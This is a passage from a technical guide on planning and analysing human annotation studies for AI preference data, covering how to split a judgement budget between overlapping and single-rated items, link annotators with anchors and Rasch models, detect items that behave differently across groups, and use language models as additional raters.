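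*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* supports the same advice for translation. It uses nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to simulate pairs of studies, and measures how often the second study confirms the direction of every significant difference in the first. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The paper cautions that other tasks and less expert raters may have different patterns of noise.

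These results depend on the fact that, in both studies, the same person judged all the systems' outputs for a given input. A harsh annotator therefore lowered every system's score equally. When different raters judge different people, a harsh rater lowers only some people's scores. In *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation*, dividing examinees among separate groups of raters biased the estimates of their ability.

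### Studies that favour more judges

More judges per item become valuable when the aim is to capture the full range of human answers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used simulated ratings based on real datasets to examine how many items and ratings it would take to tell two imaginary AI models apart. One model's answers had the same distribution as the human answers, while the other's were slightly distorted.

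The result depended on how they scored the models. One score measured the distance between a model's average answer and the average human answer on each item. For this score, it was better to shift the budget towards more ratings per item, up to 100. Another score only counted the items on which each model came closer to the humans, and for this score it was better to have more items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the score for data with categories instead of ratings. For every dataset, at least one score needed no more than 1,000 judgements in total, and the sufficient plan with the fewest total judgements almost always had more than ten per item.

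Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody rated more than one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real ratings whose annotators they could identify. They used the part of DICES in which every annotator rated all 350 conversations. In one version of the simulation they drew a new set of annotators for each conversation, and in the other they used the same set for all of them, so that each person's habits carried over.

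They tested whether a study could detect that 30% of a model's answers had been randomly altered. With a score based on the distance between label distributions, 1,000 judgements were enough in both versions, but the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 when the same people rated everything. A likely reason is that extra items from the same raters repeat those raters' habits, while extra raters average them out. When only 20% of the answers were altered, the necessary budget also rose, from 1,000 judgements to 2,500. The best rater counts are approximate because the simulation increased the number of raters in steps of 20 and stopped at 100.

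Isolated batches further increased the number of judgements needed. In a dataset of toxic comments, a separate small group of people had rated all 20 comments in each batch. Pandita and colleagues found that 500 judgements were enough for seven of their eight scores when they ignored the batches, but those scores needed between 1,000 and 2,500 when they kept the batches intact. Raters differ in their habits, and a few batches include only a few raters. This should be less of a problem with balanced packs, because each annotator works on eight packs and shares each one with different people, but Pandita and colleagues did not test overlapping plans.

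These findings support using more raters, but they give little reason to use very few items. A plan with 1,000 judgements and 100 raters per conversation covers only ten conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the random alterations affected all conversations alike. A real chatbot may do badly only on medical questions or only in Hindi, and ten conversations could easily miss that.

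### The value of a second and third label

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used three datasets of conversations in which three annotators had labelled the emotion in each line. They compared spreading labels evenly across the lines with giving some lines all three labels and the rest none, at budgets averaging from half a label to two and a half labels per line. They then measured how well the labels on one line predicted the three annotators' labels on the next.

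Spreading the labels did better in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and significantly better in 14. This is strong evidence for spreading when the aim is prediction across a conversation, although the test puts concentrating the labels at a disadvantage because doing so leaves many lines unlabeled.

A second experiment measured how much other people's labels help to predict one more annotator's label on the same line. In IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted dialogues, the first label raised the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct answer by 79%, and the second raised it by another 25%. In EmoWOZ, which contains conversations with a booking assistant, the gains were 20% and 7%. The second label helped in both datasets, but much less than the first.

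Wen and colleagues had to treat annotators as interchangeable because the datasets did not identify them consistently. Their results therefore measure how much a label adds to the description of an item, but not how much it helps link annotators, which requires at least two labels on the same item.

### Spending more on some items or people

Items don't all need the same number of judges. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that predicts, before annotation, which lines will benefit most from extra labels. On two of the datasets, it did better than spreading labels evenly at all five budgets. On EmoWOZ, where the available features predicted almost nothing, it did worse. A team should test such a method on pilot data before relying on it.

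Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language and concluded that some items need more annotators, or more varied ones, than others. They suggest, for example, asking many women from different backgrounds about slurs aimed at women. Uneven assignment can also produce misleading results. In one dataset, with about four annotators per item, comments full of slang and misspellings happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. Maurer and colleagues attribute the apparent religious difference in how people read slang to the way the data were sampled. If a team assigns extra annotators to selected items, they should come from every group it wants to compare.

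A team might also ask some people more questions than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) divides a fixed number of questions among user profiles to maximise a measure of social welfare, and uses a model to predict the answers to questions it does not ask. The best division depends on the measure. Under one that gives extra weight to the worst-served users, for example, more questions would go to people whose choices the model predicts badly. Each profile can have its own pair of responses to a prompt, so the method does not guarantee any overlap. A team that wants to compare people could first set aside the judgements needed for linking, then use the method to allocate the rest.

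### Sharing with a few people or with many

After deciding how much overlap to have, a team must still choose which annotators share items. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared ways to link raters who score examinees. With two raters per examinee, errors were smaller when each rater shared many examinees with two other raters than when each shared one examinee with each of many others. The differences were small, especially for estimates of examinees' ability.

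This disagrees with the circuit calculation for the 57 annotators, in which a ring did far worse than an even spread. One reason may be panel size, since a ring does less harm in a small panel. Another may be how the errors were calculated. Some rating programs compute each rater's standard error as if everyone else's severity were known exactly, which leaves out the errors that build up around a ring. With 57 people, the team should calculate the errors for its own plan instead of treating either result as a general rule.

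DeMars and colleagues also studied plans in which most examinees had only one rater. Among these plans, errors were smallest when all raters scored a common linking set, though still larger than when every examinee had two raters. This fits the calculations for the running example, where ten anchors linked people less precisely than two judges per item. If most items can have only one judgement, the best use of the remaining judgements is a common set of anchors.

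### The three designs in the running example

All three plans below use 57 annotators with 80 judgements each.

| Plan | Items covered | Judgements per item | Items that two annotators share | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten anchors | 4,000 | 57 for each anchor, 1 for the rest | 10 | Severity; tastes and disagreement on the anchors only |
| Balanced packs | 570 | 8 | 10 | Severity; a map of several dimensions; rough disagreement on every item |
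| Random draws from 4,000 items | about 2,735 | 1.7 on average | 1.6 on average | Severity; average disagreement; at most a map of two dimensions |

The plans measure an average preference almost equally well. With the variances used above, the standard error is about 0.03 for all of them, because the small number of annotators causes more than three quarters of the variance. A plan with no overlap would only reduce the standard error to 0.028. A team with 57 people loses very little precision in the average by choosing packs, as long as 570 items are enough to represent the prompts it cares about.

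The plans differ greatly in how precisely they measure disagreement. When judges split evenly, the standard error is 0.07 for an anchor and 0.18 for an item in a pack. Under random draws, 54% of the judged items have only one judge, so they can't be used to measure disagreement. The other 1,265 items can still give a good estimate of average disagreement.

### Costs beyond the labels

Labels may be only a small part of the total cost. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training reward models, puts the cost of each annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. At those prices, the 4,560 judgements in the running example would cost $456 to $3,192.

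Translation can cost far more. Suppose each item has 400 words and translation into each of four more languages costs ten cents a word. Translating ten anchors would cost $1,600, while translating the 570 items in the packs would cost $91,200. Machine translation is cheaper, but it may change the formality or warmth of a response, which is a serious problem if the team wants to compare preferences for those qualities. One compromise is to translate only the anchors and give each language its own packs, although the comparison between languages then depends entirely on the anchors.

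Balanced packs also take more scheduling than random draws, because the team has to fill almost every list. Sometimes the material restricts who can judge what. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, only specially trained annotators from the research institute NASK judged prompts on controversial or toxic topics. External annotators received only neutral prompts. This protected them from distressing material but also separated the two groups.

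Everyone on the PLLuM project went through a calibration phase before starting. The items in such a phase can also serve as anchors if everyone judges the same ones and the team keeps the labels. But PLLuM admitted only people who agreed sufficiently with expert labels, which would remove some of the disagreement that a preference study is meant to measure. Neutral calibration items would also reveal little about how the two groups differ on controversial ones. It is safer to have the trained group judge some of the neutral packs and to ask for volunteers from the external group to judge a few sensitive items.

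Fatigue is also a problem, because 80 judgements at two minutes each take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Splitting the work into sessions helps, but people may not come back for the second one. The team should record the session and batch of every judgement, which takes almost no effort. Maurer and colleagues could not account for differences between batches because none of their four datasets included batch codes.

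The effect of lost coverage is harder to measure. A topic that makes up 0.2% of all prompts has a 32% chance of being absent from a random sample of 570, but almost no chance of being absent from 4,000. Its absence matters if the topic is suicide or vaccination. Extra items are much less useful if they resemble the ones the team already has, or if their labels are poor. In an early test for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data hardly improved the reward model.

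### A mixed plan of 100 judgements

A team that wants some of everything can combine the designs. If each of the 57 annotators makes 100 judgements, a reasonable starting point is:

| Part | Judgements per annotator | Items in total | Judges per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 10 | 10 | 57 |
| Balanced packs | 80 | 570 | 8 |
| Annotators' own prompts | 10 | 570 | 1 |

The dataset then has 1,150 items, and any two annotators share 20 of them. The plan takes 5,700 judgements, a quarter more than the original budget.

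Most of the information about individuals comes from the packs. Adding the anchors reduces the error in a severity difference only from 0.17 to 0.16, so they would hardly be worth their share of the budget if the team never hired anyone else. Their main use is to link later batches. They also show disagreement on a few important items much more clearly, and keep everyone directly comparable if some people leave before finishing their packs.

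The annotators' own prompts show what people actually ask and how they react to answers that matter to them, but do not link annotators to one another. The team can also use these prompts as material for the next round of packs if their writers agree and it removes any personal information.

The team can change the split between overlap and coverage by resizing the packs, without changing the layout. Removing one item from every pack frees eight judgements per person. The team can then replace 57 items judged by eight people each with up to 456 items judged by one person each, but every two annotators will share one fewer item.

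The same method fits the mixed plan into the original budget of 80 judgements. With packs of eight items, each person judges 10 anchors, 64 items in packs and 6 prompts of their own. The dataset has 808 items, any two annotators share 18 items, and the error in a severity difference is 0.17, the same as in the plan that uses the whole budget on packs.

Several circumstances call for different shares:

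- If the main aim is a population average, the team should move most of the budget to items with one judge and hire more people for fewer judgements each.
- If it wants to know which particular items divide people, or to map more dimensions of taste, it should keep the packs and cut the own prompts first. With twice as many annotators, it could run two copies of the layout and have 16 judges per item.
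- If it needs to separate lasting disagreement from noise, it can use most of the ten own-prompt judgements for repeats.
- If it will add annotators from other countries or in later years, it should use more anchors.

In the last case, as with the exam candidates, more people can't make up for too few anchors. Suppose 40 newcomers judge the same ten anchors as the original 57. With one-point noise, the difference between the two groups' average severities has an error of only 0.07. But if the groups also differ in taste, and that difference varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.5, using only ten anchors adds an error of 0.5/√10 = 0.16, however many people judge them. With 40 anchors, this added error falls to 0.08.

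All these choices depend on variances that the team doesn't know at the start. A pilot in which ten people judge the same 40 items would take 400 judgements and give rough estimates of the item, annotator and residual variances. With only ten people, the estimate of the annotator variance could easily be wrong by half, so the team should double and halve it and check whether its preferred shares still look sensible.

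## Fitting the common scale and checking that the link holds

After collecting the labels, the team can estimate everyone's position on a common scale. Fitting software usually returns a number for every annotator and item, even when the overlap doesn't support it, so the team also has to check that the link holds.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The severity model used so far works in rating points. This causes trouble near the ends of the scale, where linear linking turned a 5 from Ben into a 9. It also assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. The many-facet Rasch model, which the measurement researcher John Linacre set out in 1989, avoids both problems by modelling the odds of choosing one rating over the rating just below it:

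log [P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θ(i) − δ(c) − α(a) − τ(k)

Here θ(i) is the quality of item i, α(a) is the severity of annotator a, and τ(k) is the threshold between ratings k − 1 and k. δ(c) is the difficulty of getting a high rating on question c, which matters when annotators answer several questions about each response, such as whether it is accurate and whether it is polite. All four are measured in logits. One logit is a difference of one in the logarithm of the odds.

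Suppose a response has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and the threshold are both 0. If Ana's severity is 0, her odds of giving the higher of the two ratings are 2.7 to 1. If Ben's severity is 1, his odds are even. The model never predicts a rating outside the scale, however severe or lenient an annotator is.

Like the simpler model, this one assumes invariance, which means it assumes that Ben is equally severe about everything. The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) explains that when ratings fit the model well enough, the estimates for the people being examined don't depend on which raters they happened to get. If the fit is poor, the estimates may depend on the raters.

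When people choose between options, their severity cancels out, so the team instead estimates each person's weights on a map of tastes. Most of the same checks apply to these weights.

### Fitting everything at once or batch by batch

Suppose the 57 original annotators and 40 newcomers from another country have judged the same ten anchors. The team can put both groups on one scale in three ways.

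In a joint fit, the software estimates all the severities and qualities together, with a single quality for each anchor that applies to everyone. This is usually the most precise method because it uses all the overlap, including indirect links. But if the two groups see an anchor differently, the estimate of its quality is a compromise between them, and the disagreement is easy to miss.

In separate fits, the team analyses each group alone and then aligns the results. Suppose each fit sets the group's average severity to zero, and the ten anchors have an average estimated quality of 4.6 in the first fit and 4.1 in the second. The anchors are the same responses in both fits, so the newcomers must be 0.5 points harsher on average. Adding 0.5 to all the newcomers' severities, and to the qualities estimated from their ratings, puts both groups on the first scale. For a map of several dimensions,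 the team has to estimate a conversion table instead of one constant.

The third method fixes the anchors at their values from the first fit and estimates everything else from the newcomers' ratings. The original scores never change, which helps if the team has already published them, but any errors in the old anchor values carry over to the new scale. Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Equating/Linking with Anchors* (2004) describes a test for this. For each anchor, the analyst compares the fixed value with the value the new ratings alone would give, and divides the difference by its standard error. The analyst then stops fixing any anchor that has clearly moved, so it no longer affects the link.

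The same note recommends first plotting the two sets of anchor values against each other. If the best-fitting line has a slope far from 1, the two scales have different units and one needs to be rescaled before linking. Separate fits make this plot possible, so the team should start with them even if it takes its final numbers from a joint fit.

### When the software supplies the missing link

Many programs add a prior, or an equivalent penalty called regularisation, that pulls every estimate towards an average. This prevents absurd values when an annotator has made only a few judgements, but it also makes the program return a single answer even when the data allow infinitely many.

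Take Ana and Ben without R7, their only shared response. They have three ratings each, with averages two points apart. Now suppose the software assumes that quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of one point, and that severity varies between people with some standard deviation that the user chooses. Ignoring noise, it splits the gap of 2 as follows:

| Assumed spread of severity | Estimated severity gap | Estimated quality gap |
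|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

Every row uses the same ratings, so the differences come entirely from the assumption. More data would make the output look more convincing. With 80 responses each and an assumed spread of 1, the software would report a severity gap of 1.98 with a standard error of 0.16, even though Ana and Ben still had no rated items in common.

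This answer is reasonable if the team assigned responses at random, because the prior then describes how the responses were drawn. It is wrong if Ana wrote harder prompts than Ben, and the standard error would be small even then.

Some analysts make the assumption explicit through group anchoring, which joins disconnected groups by fixing each group's average at a chosen value. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested this method in simulations and on 13 raters' scores for 75 high-school musicians. The students' estimates generally matched those from complete data about as closely as estimates from partly connected plans did. Estimates of the raters' severities were less stable.

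A simple test is to halve and double the assumed spread and fit again. In the table, this moves the severity gap from 0.86 to 1.85. If Ana and Ben had been in the balanced-pack plan, where the error was 0.17, the same changes would only move an estimated gap of 2 to between about 1.89 and 1.99. For a map of tastes, the team can also refit from different random starting points and see whether predictions across groups change. This test can miss the problem because some penalties lead to the same arbitrary answer every time.

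### Connections after dropout and exclusions

First, the team repeats the connectivity tests from the planning stage on the labels that remain after it removes careless annotators. The link is broken if the graph now has more than one piece or, for a map, if the random-point test fails. A sharp rise in the largest error between two annotators suggests that the link is weak.

If the team excludes 14 of its 57 annotators, about a quarter, any two of the remaining 43 still share ten items under the balanced plan. But the average pack now has six judges instead of eight, and typically about one pack will have three or fewer, which is too few to add anything to a map of rank 3.

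An annotator who gave every response a 7 has no finite estimate, even though they are connected in the graph. The same is true of a response that wins every comparison. The team should also compare exclusion rates between groups, because a filter that removes many more people from one country changes the population the scale describes.

### Items that work differently for different groups

An item shows differential item functioning when one group rates it differently than the group's position on the scale predicts. To find such items, the team fits the model and calculates how far each group's average rating of each item is from the model's prediction. A shared item is suspect if these deviations differ between groups by several standard errors.

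Anchors suit this test well because everyone judges them. With a residual spread of 0.8 points, the difference in average rating between groups of 57 and 40 people on one anchor has a standard error of 0.17. Items in packs are much harder to test. If each has four judges from each of two countries, the standard error is 0.57, and testing all 570 items at the usual 5% level would produce about 28 false alarms. Pooling similar items is better, for example to test whether the countries differ on formal responses in general.

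One faulty anchor can also make good ones look faulty. Suppose the newcomers rate one of the ten anchors 1.5 points higher than their severity predicts, and rate the other nine exactly as predicted. The link averages over all ten, so the faulty anchor shifts it by 0.15. That anchor then appears to be off by 1.35, and each good anchor by −0.15. With groups of 57 and 40 people, an error of −0.15 would be too small to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be four standard errors from zero, and the test would flag all ten anchors.

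Education researchers have studied the same problem from the raters' side as differential rater functioning, in which a rater is harsher on one group of students than on another. Wind and Ge (2021), in *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks*, tested statistics for detecting this on realistic rating plans in which most raters never scored the same student. The statistics could detect biased raters, but their sensitivity varied with the plan. Finding no bias in sparse data is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. The team can find out how weak by simulating ratings for its own assignment plan with a bias of known size and counting how often the test detects it.

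*Does Sparseness Matter* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) compared many-facet Rasch analysis with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. In simulated sparse data, the Rasch analysis more readily revealed bias and overuse of the middle of the scale.

Wind (2022) notes that sparse plans can make false alarms worse, and adapts a stepwise method to separate them from real bias. Working in steps also helps with the ten anchors. When the team gives the worst anchor a separate value for each group, refits and tests again, the nine false differences of −0.15 disappear.

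### Refitting without each anchor

The team next recalculates the link ten times, leaving out a different anchor each time. Suppose nine anchors put the newcomers 0.50 points below the original group, and the faulty one, which they rated 1.5 points too high, puts them 1.00 point above it. The average is

(9 × (−0.50) + 1.00) / 10 = −0.35

so the newcomers look 0.35 points harsher than the original group instead of 0.50. Leaving out the faulty anchor moves the link by 0.15, while leaving out any other moves it by less than 0.02. One anchor with far more influence than the rest is the thing to look for.

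An error of 0.15 shifts every comparison between a newcomer and an original annotator, but no comparison within either group. The error hardly matters if Ana and a newcomer differ by two points, but it matters a great deal if the team wants to report that one country rates responses 0.3 points higher than the other. As with Benton and Carroll's exam candidates, recruiting more people would not reduce the error.

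The same fault would move the link further if there were fewer anchors. The shift would be 0.375 with four equally weighted anchors and the full 1.5 with only one. The weights in a joint fit are rarely quite equal, so the team should measure each anchor's effect by refitting instead of assuming a tenth.

Leaving out one anchor at a time can understate an error that several anchors share. If two anchors are each off by 1.5 in the same direction, the link is wrong by 0.30, but removing either one moves it by only 0.13. Leaving out all the anchors on one topic, or all those by one translator, would reveal more of a shared error.

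### Predicting ratings across the link

Researchers often test a model by hiding some labels at random and predicting them from the rest. This is a poor test of the link between annotators' scales, because even if Ana and Ben share no items, a model can still predict each person's hidden ratings quite well from their other ratings.

A suitable test has to predict one group's ratings from the other's. The team hides all the newcomers' ratings of one anchor, fits the model again, and predicts those ratings from the original group's judgements of the anchor and the newcomers' severities. It then repeats this for the other anchors. There is cause for concern if the predictions are consistently too high or too low for one group, or if they miss by much more than predictions within a group do.

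Suppose predictions are off by 0.8 points within the original group but by 1.1 across the link. The extra disagreement between the groups then has a spread of √(1.1² − 0.8²), or about 0.75 points. The model has put both groups on one scale, but it predicts the newcomers' views of particular responses much less accurately.

Repeat ratings by the same annotator show how much of the error is unavoidable. If noise alone has a spread of 0.53, no model can predict individual ratings with an error much below that.

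### Changes over time

People can become harsher as they tire or more lenient as they get used to chatbots. If the order of the items varied between people, the team can check for this by comparing each person's severity in the first and second halves of the work. If average severity changes by more than the estimation error can explain, the team can correct for it by giving each period its own severity. But this correction doesn't work if the anchors change their positions relative to each other, because then the link itself has changed.

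*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* links each rater's severity in one period to their severity in the period before. This helps estimate gradual changes when there are few ratings per period, but it relies on a prior, so the earlier test of halving and doubling the prior's width applies here too.

If people recruited a year later rate the anchors lower, they may be harsher than the original annotators, or everyone's opinions may have changed. The team can separate these explanations by asking some of the original annotators to rate the anchors again. If ten of them rerate all ten anchors, the average change has a standard error of about 0.07 points from noise, because each person's tastes for those anchors mostly cancel out when their old and new ratings are compared.

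When language models grade essays, the scale can move suddenly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays, and most of the same models score 1,400 English ones. Severity differed between the older and newer model in all five pairs he compared, by up to 133 points on the Portuguese exam's 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100. One provider withdrew access to a model during the study, which made it impossible to rescore the anchors with that model, and the same problem arises when an annotator leaves without notice.

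### Adding a dimension

The last check is to add a second dimension of taste to the model and see whether the misfit disappears. In the earlier example, Ana rated the formal response R7 higher than Ben did, and Ben rated the chatty response R8 higher than Ana did. A model that adjusts only for each rater's severity leaves each rater with errors of opposite sign on the two responses. If the same pattern appears on other formal and chatty responses, the second dimension will remove it.

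An extra dimension always improves the fit to the training labels, so the team should judge it by how well the model predicts held-out ratings on shared items. If those predictions clearly improve, the single scale was mixing different tastes. If only the training fit improves, the extra dimension is probably describing noise. The team also needs enough overlap to estimate the higher rank, or the new dimension too will come from the prior.

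This check also helps explain why an anchor is faulty. If a preference for formality accounts for the newcomers' unusual rating, it should also predict their ratings of other formal responses. A mistranslated sentence would affect only one item, and no dimension of taste would explain the unusual rating.

### When removing bad anchors removes the disagreement

Examination boards drop every anchor on which two groups differ. If a team studying disagreement does the same, the remaining anchors show only differences in severity, and the results may miss the pluralism the team set out to measure.

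The team can remove an item from the link but keep it in the dataset by giving it a separate value for each group and using the other anchors to align the scales. The team can then report the difference between the item's two values as a result. This works well when most anchors mean the same thing to both groups.

The other reply is that the data cannot show which anchors are neutral. Suppose the newcomers rate formal responses one point higher than the original group does, and chatty ones one point lower. Seven of the ten anchors are formal and three are chatty, so the link makes the newcomers look 0.4 points more lenient. The chatty anchors fit worse, with errors of −1.4 compared with 0.6 for the formal ones. If the team removes them, the remaining seven agree perfectly, and the newcomers look a full point more lenient. With equal numbers of formal and chatty anchors, the two groups would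 have looked equally severe, so removing the outliers moves the link further from that result and makes a difference in taste look like a difference in leniency. On this view, the team should choose anchors that represent its items before it sees any ratings, and keep them even when the groups disagree.

The two replies are partly compatible. The newcomers favour formal over chatty responses by two points more than the original group does, whichever anchors the team uses. The choice of anchors changes only how much of the difference between the groups is attributed to severity and how much to taste. The team can therefore report the two-point contrast with confidence, and give the severity difference under each reasonable set of anchors. It should still remove an anchor that has an identifiable fault, such as a bad translation or missing text.

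### The Measuring Hate Speech project

The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley built a linked scale with thousands of annotators. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, wanted to place social media comments on a single scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They recruited American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers answered ten questions about each comment they rated, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The full dataset has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators.

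Each annotator received 26 comments. Twenty came in five groups of four, and each group went to four annotators, so each person shared four comments with each of about 15 others. The other six came from a hand-picked reference set with ten comments for each level of the scale, and every annotator got one from each of six levels. If the draws were even, any two annotators had a 47% chance of sharing at least one reference comment, so each person was directly linked to thousands of others.

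Kennedy and colleagues confirmed that the annotators and comments formed a single network. Any two members of the network were at most six steps apart, and 3.6 on average, where each step links an annotator to a comment they rated. The design has features of both anchors and random draws. No comment was assigned to every annotator, but the reference comments received 500 to 1,200 ratings each, so losing a few hundred annotators would not have split the network.

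In this project, a severe annotator is one who needs more convincing that a comment is hateful. The estimated severities had a reliability of 0.94, meaning that real differences between people accounted for 94% of the variation in the estimates. The real differences were therefore about four times as large as the typical error. That reliability is impressive for 26 comments per person, but it is probably an overestimate, because the model treated a person's ten answers about one comment as independent when they are related. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model that accounted for this relationship would measure reliability more accurately.

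People who differ in severity will often disagree, so the researchers did not use raw agreement to judge quality. This was sensible, since *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports weak agreement on all ten questions. To find careless workers, they used infit, a statistic that compares how erratic a person's answers are with what the model predicts. Its expected value is 1, and they removed anyone above 1.9 or below 0.37. They also removed people who rarely noticed that a comment was about an identity group, though at least six of the 26 comments on every list clearly were.

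These two rules removed 24% of the annotators and left 8,472. Kennedy and colleagues then applied further filters, such as speed and location, which left 7,619. Sachdeva and colleagues, however, report 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments after all the filters. The drop from 50,070 comments to 39,565 is larger than the exclusions can easily explain. If a quarter of annotators were removed at random, only about 0.4% of comments with four judges would lose all of them.

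The infit rule can also mistake disagreement for carelessness, because someone with consistent but unusual views can look erratic in a model with only one dimension. The upper limit of 1.9 is loose enough to keep most such people, and the test of whether annotators notice identity groups detects carelessness more directly. But Sachdeva and colleagues cite a companion study in which annotators were more likely to see hateful elements in comments about groups they belonged to. A single severity estimate per person can't represent this, because the same person's severity varies by target.

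### Adding language models to the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, treated nine language models as new annotators on the Berkeley scale. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings, and estimated the models' severities and the thresholds between answers. All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median human. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of giving the next more hateful answer were about three times GPT-5.4's.

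The models still differed from people after correcting for severity. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for differential item functioning by adding a separate term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. Every model was more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than its overall severity predicted, but most were less likely than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of both humans and models judged one comment about disabled people to be violent, but 75% of humans and only 11% of models called it genocidal.

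All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, but generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine significantly more severe.

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' ratings alone and aligned it with the human one through a single question, about sentiment. The two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. Relying on one question makes the alignment fragile, because if models judge sentiment differently from people, the whole scale shifts by the full difference. That shift wouldn't affect the more important finding, which is the difference in spacing between questions.

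These results suggest that a language model cannot reliably replace overlap between human annotators. If a model judged every item in a dataset, including those that only one person has seen, it would connect all the annotators and the graph would pass every connectivity test. But if Ana had judged comments about Muslims and Ben comments about gay people, the model's different treatment of the two topics would look like a difference in severity between Ana and Ben. Calibrating the model's average against human ratings would not solve this. When Sunkavalli calibrated essay-grading models this way, the calibration removed their overall offsets but not their disagreements about particular essays.
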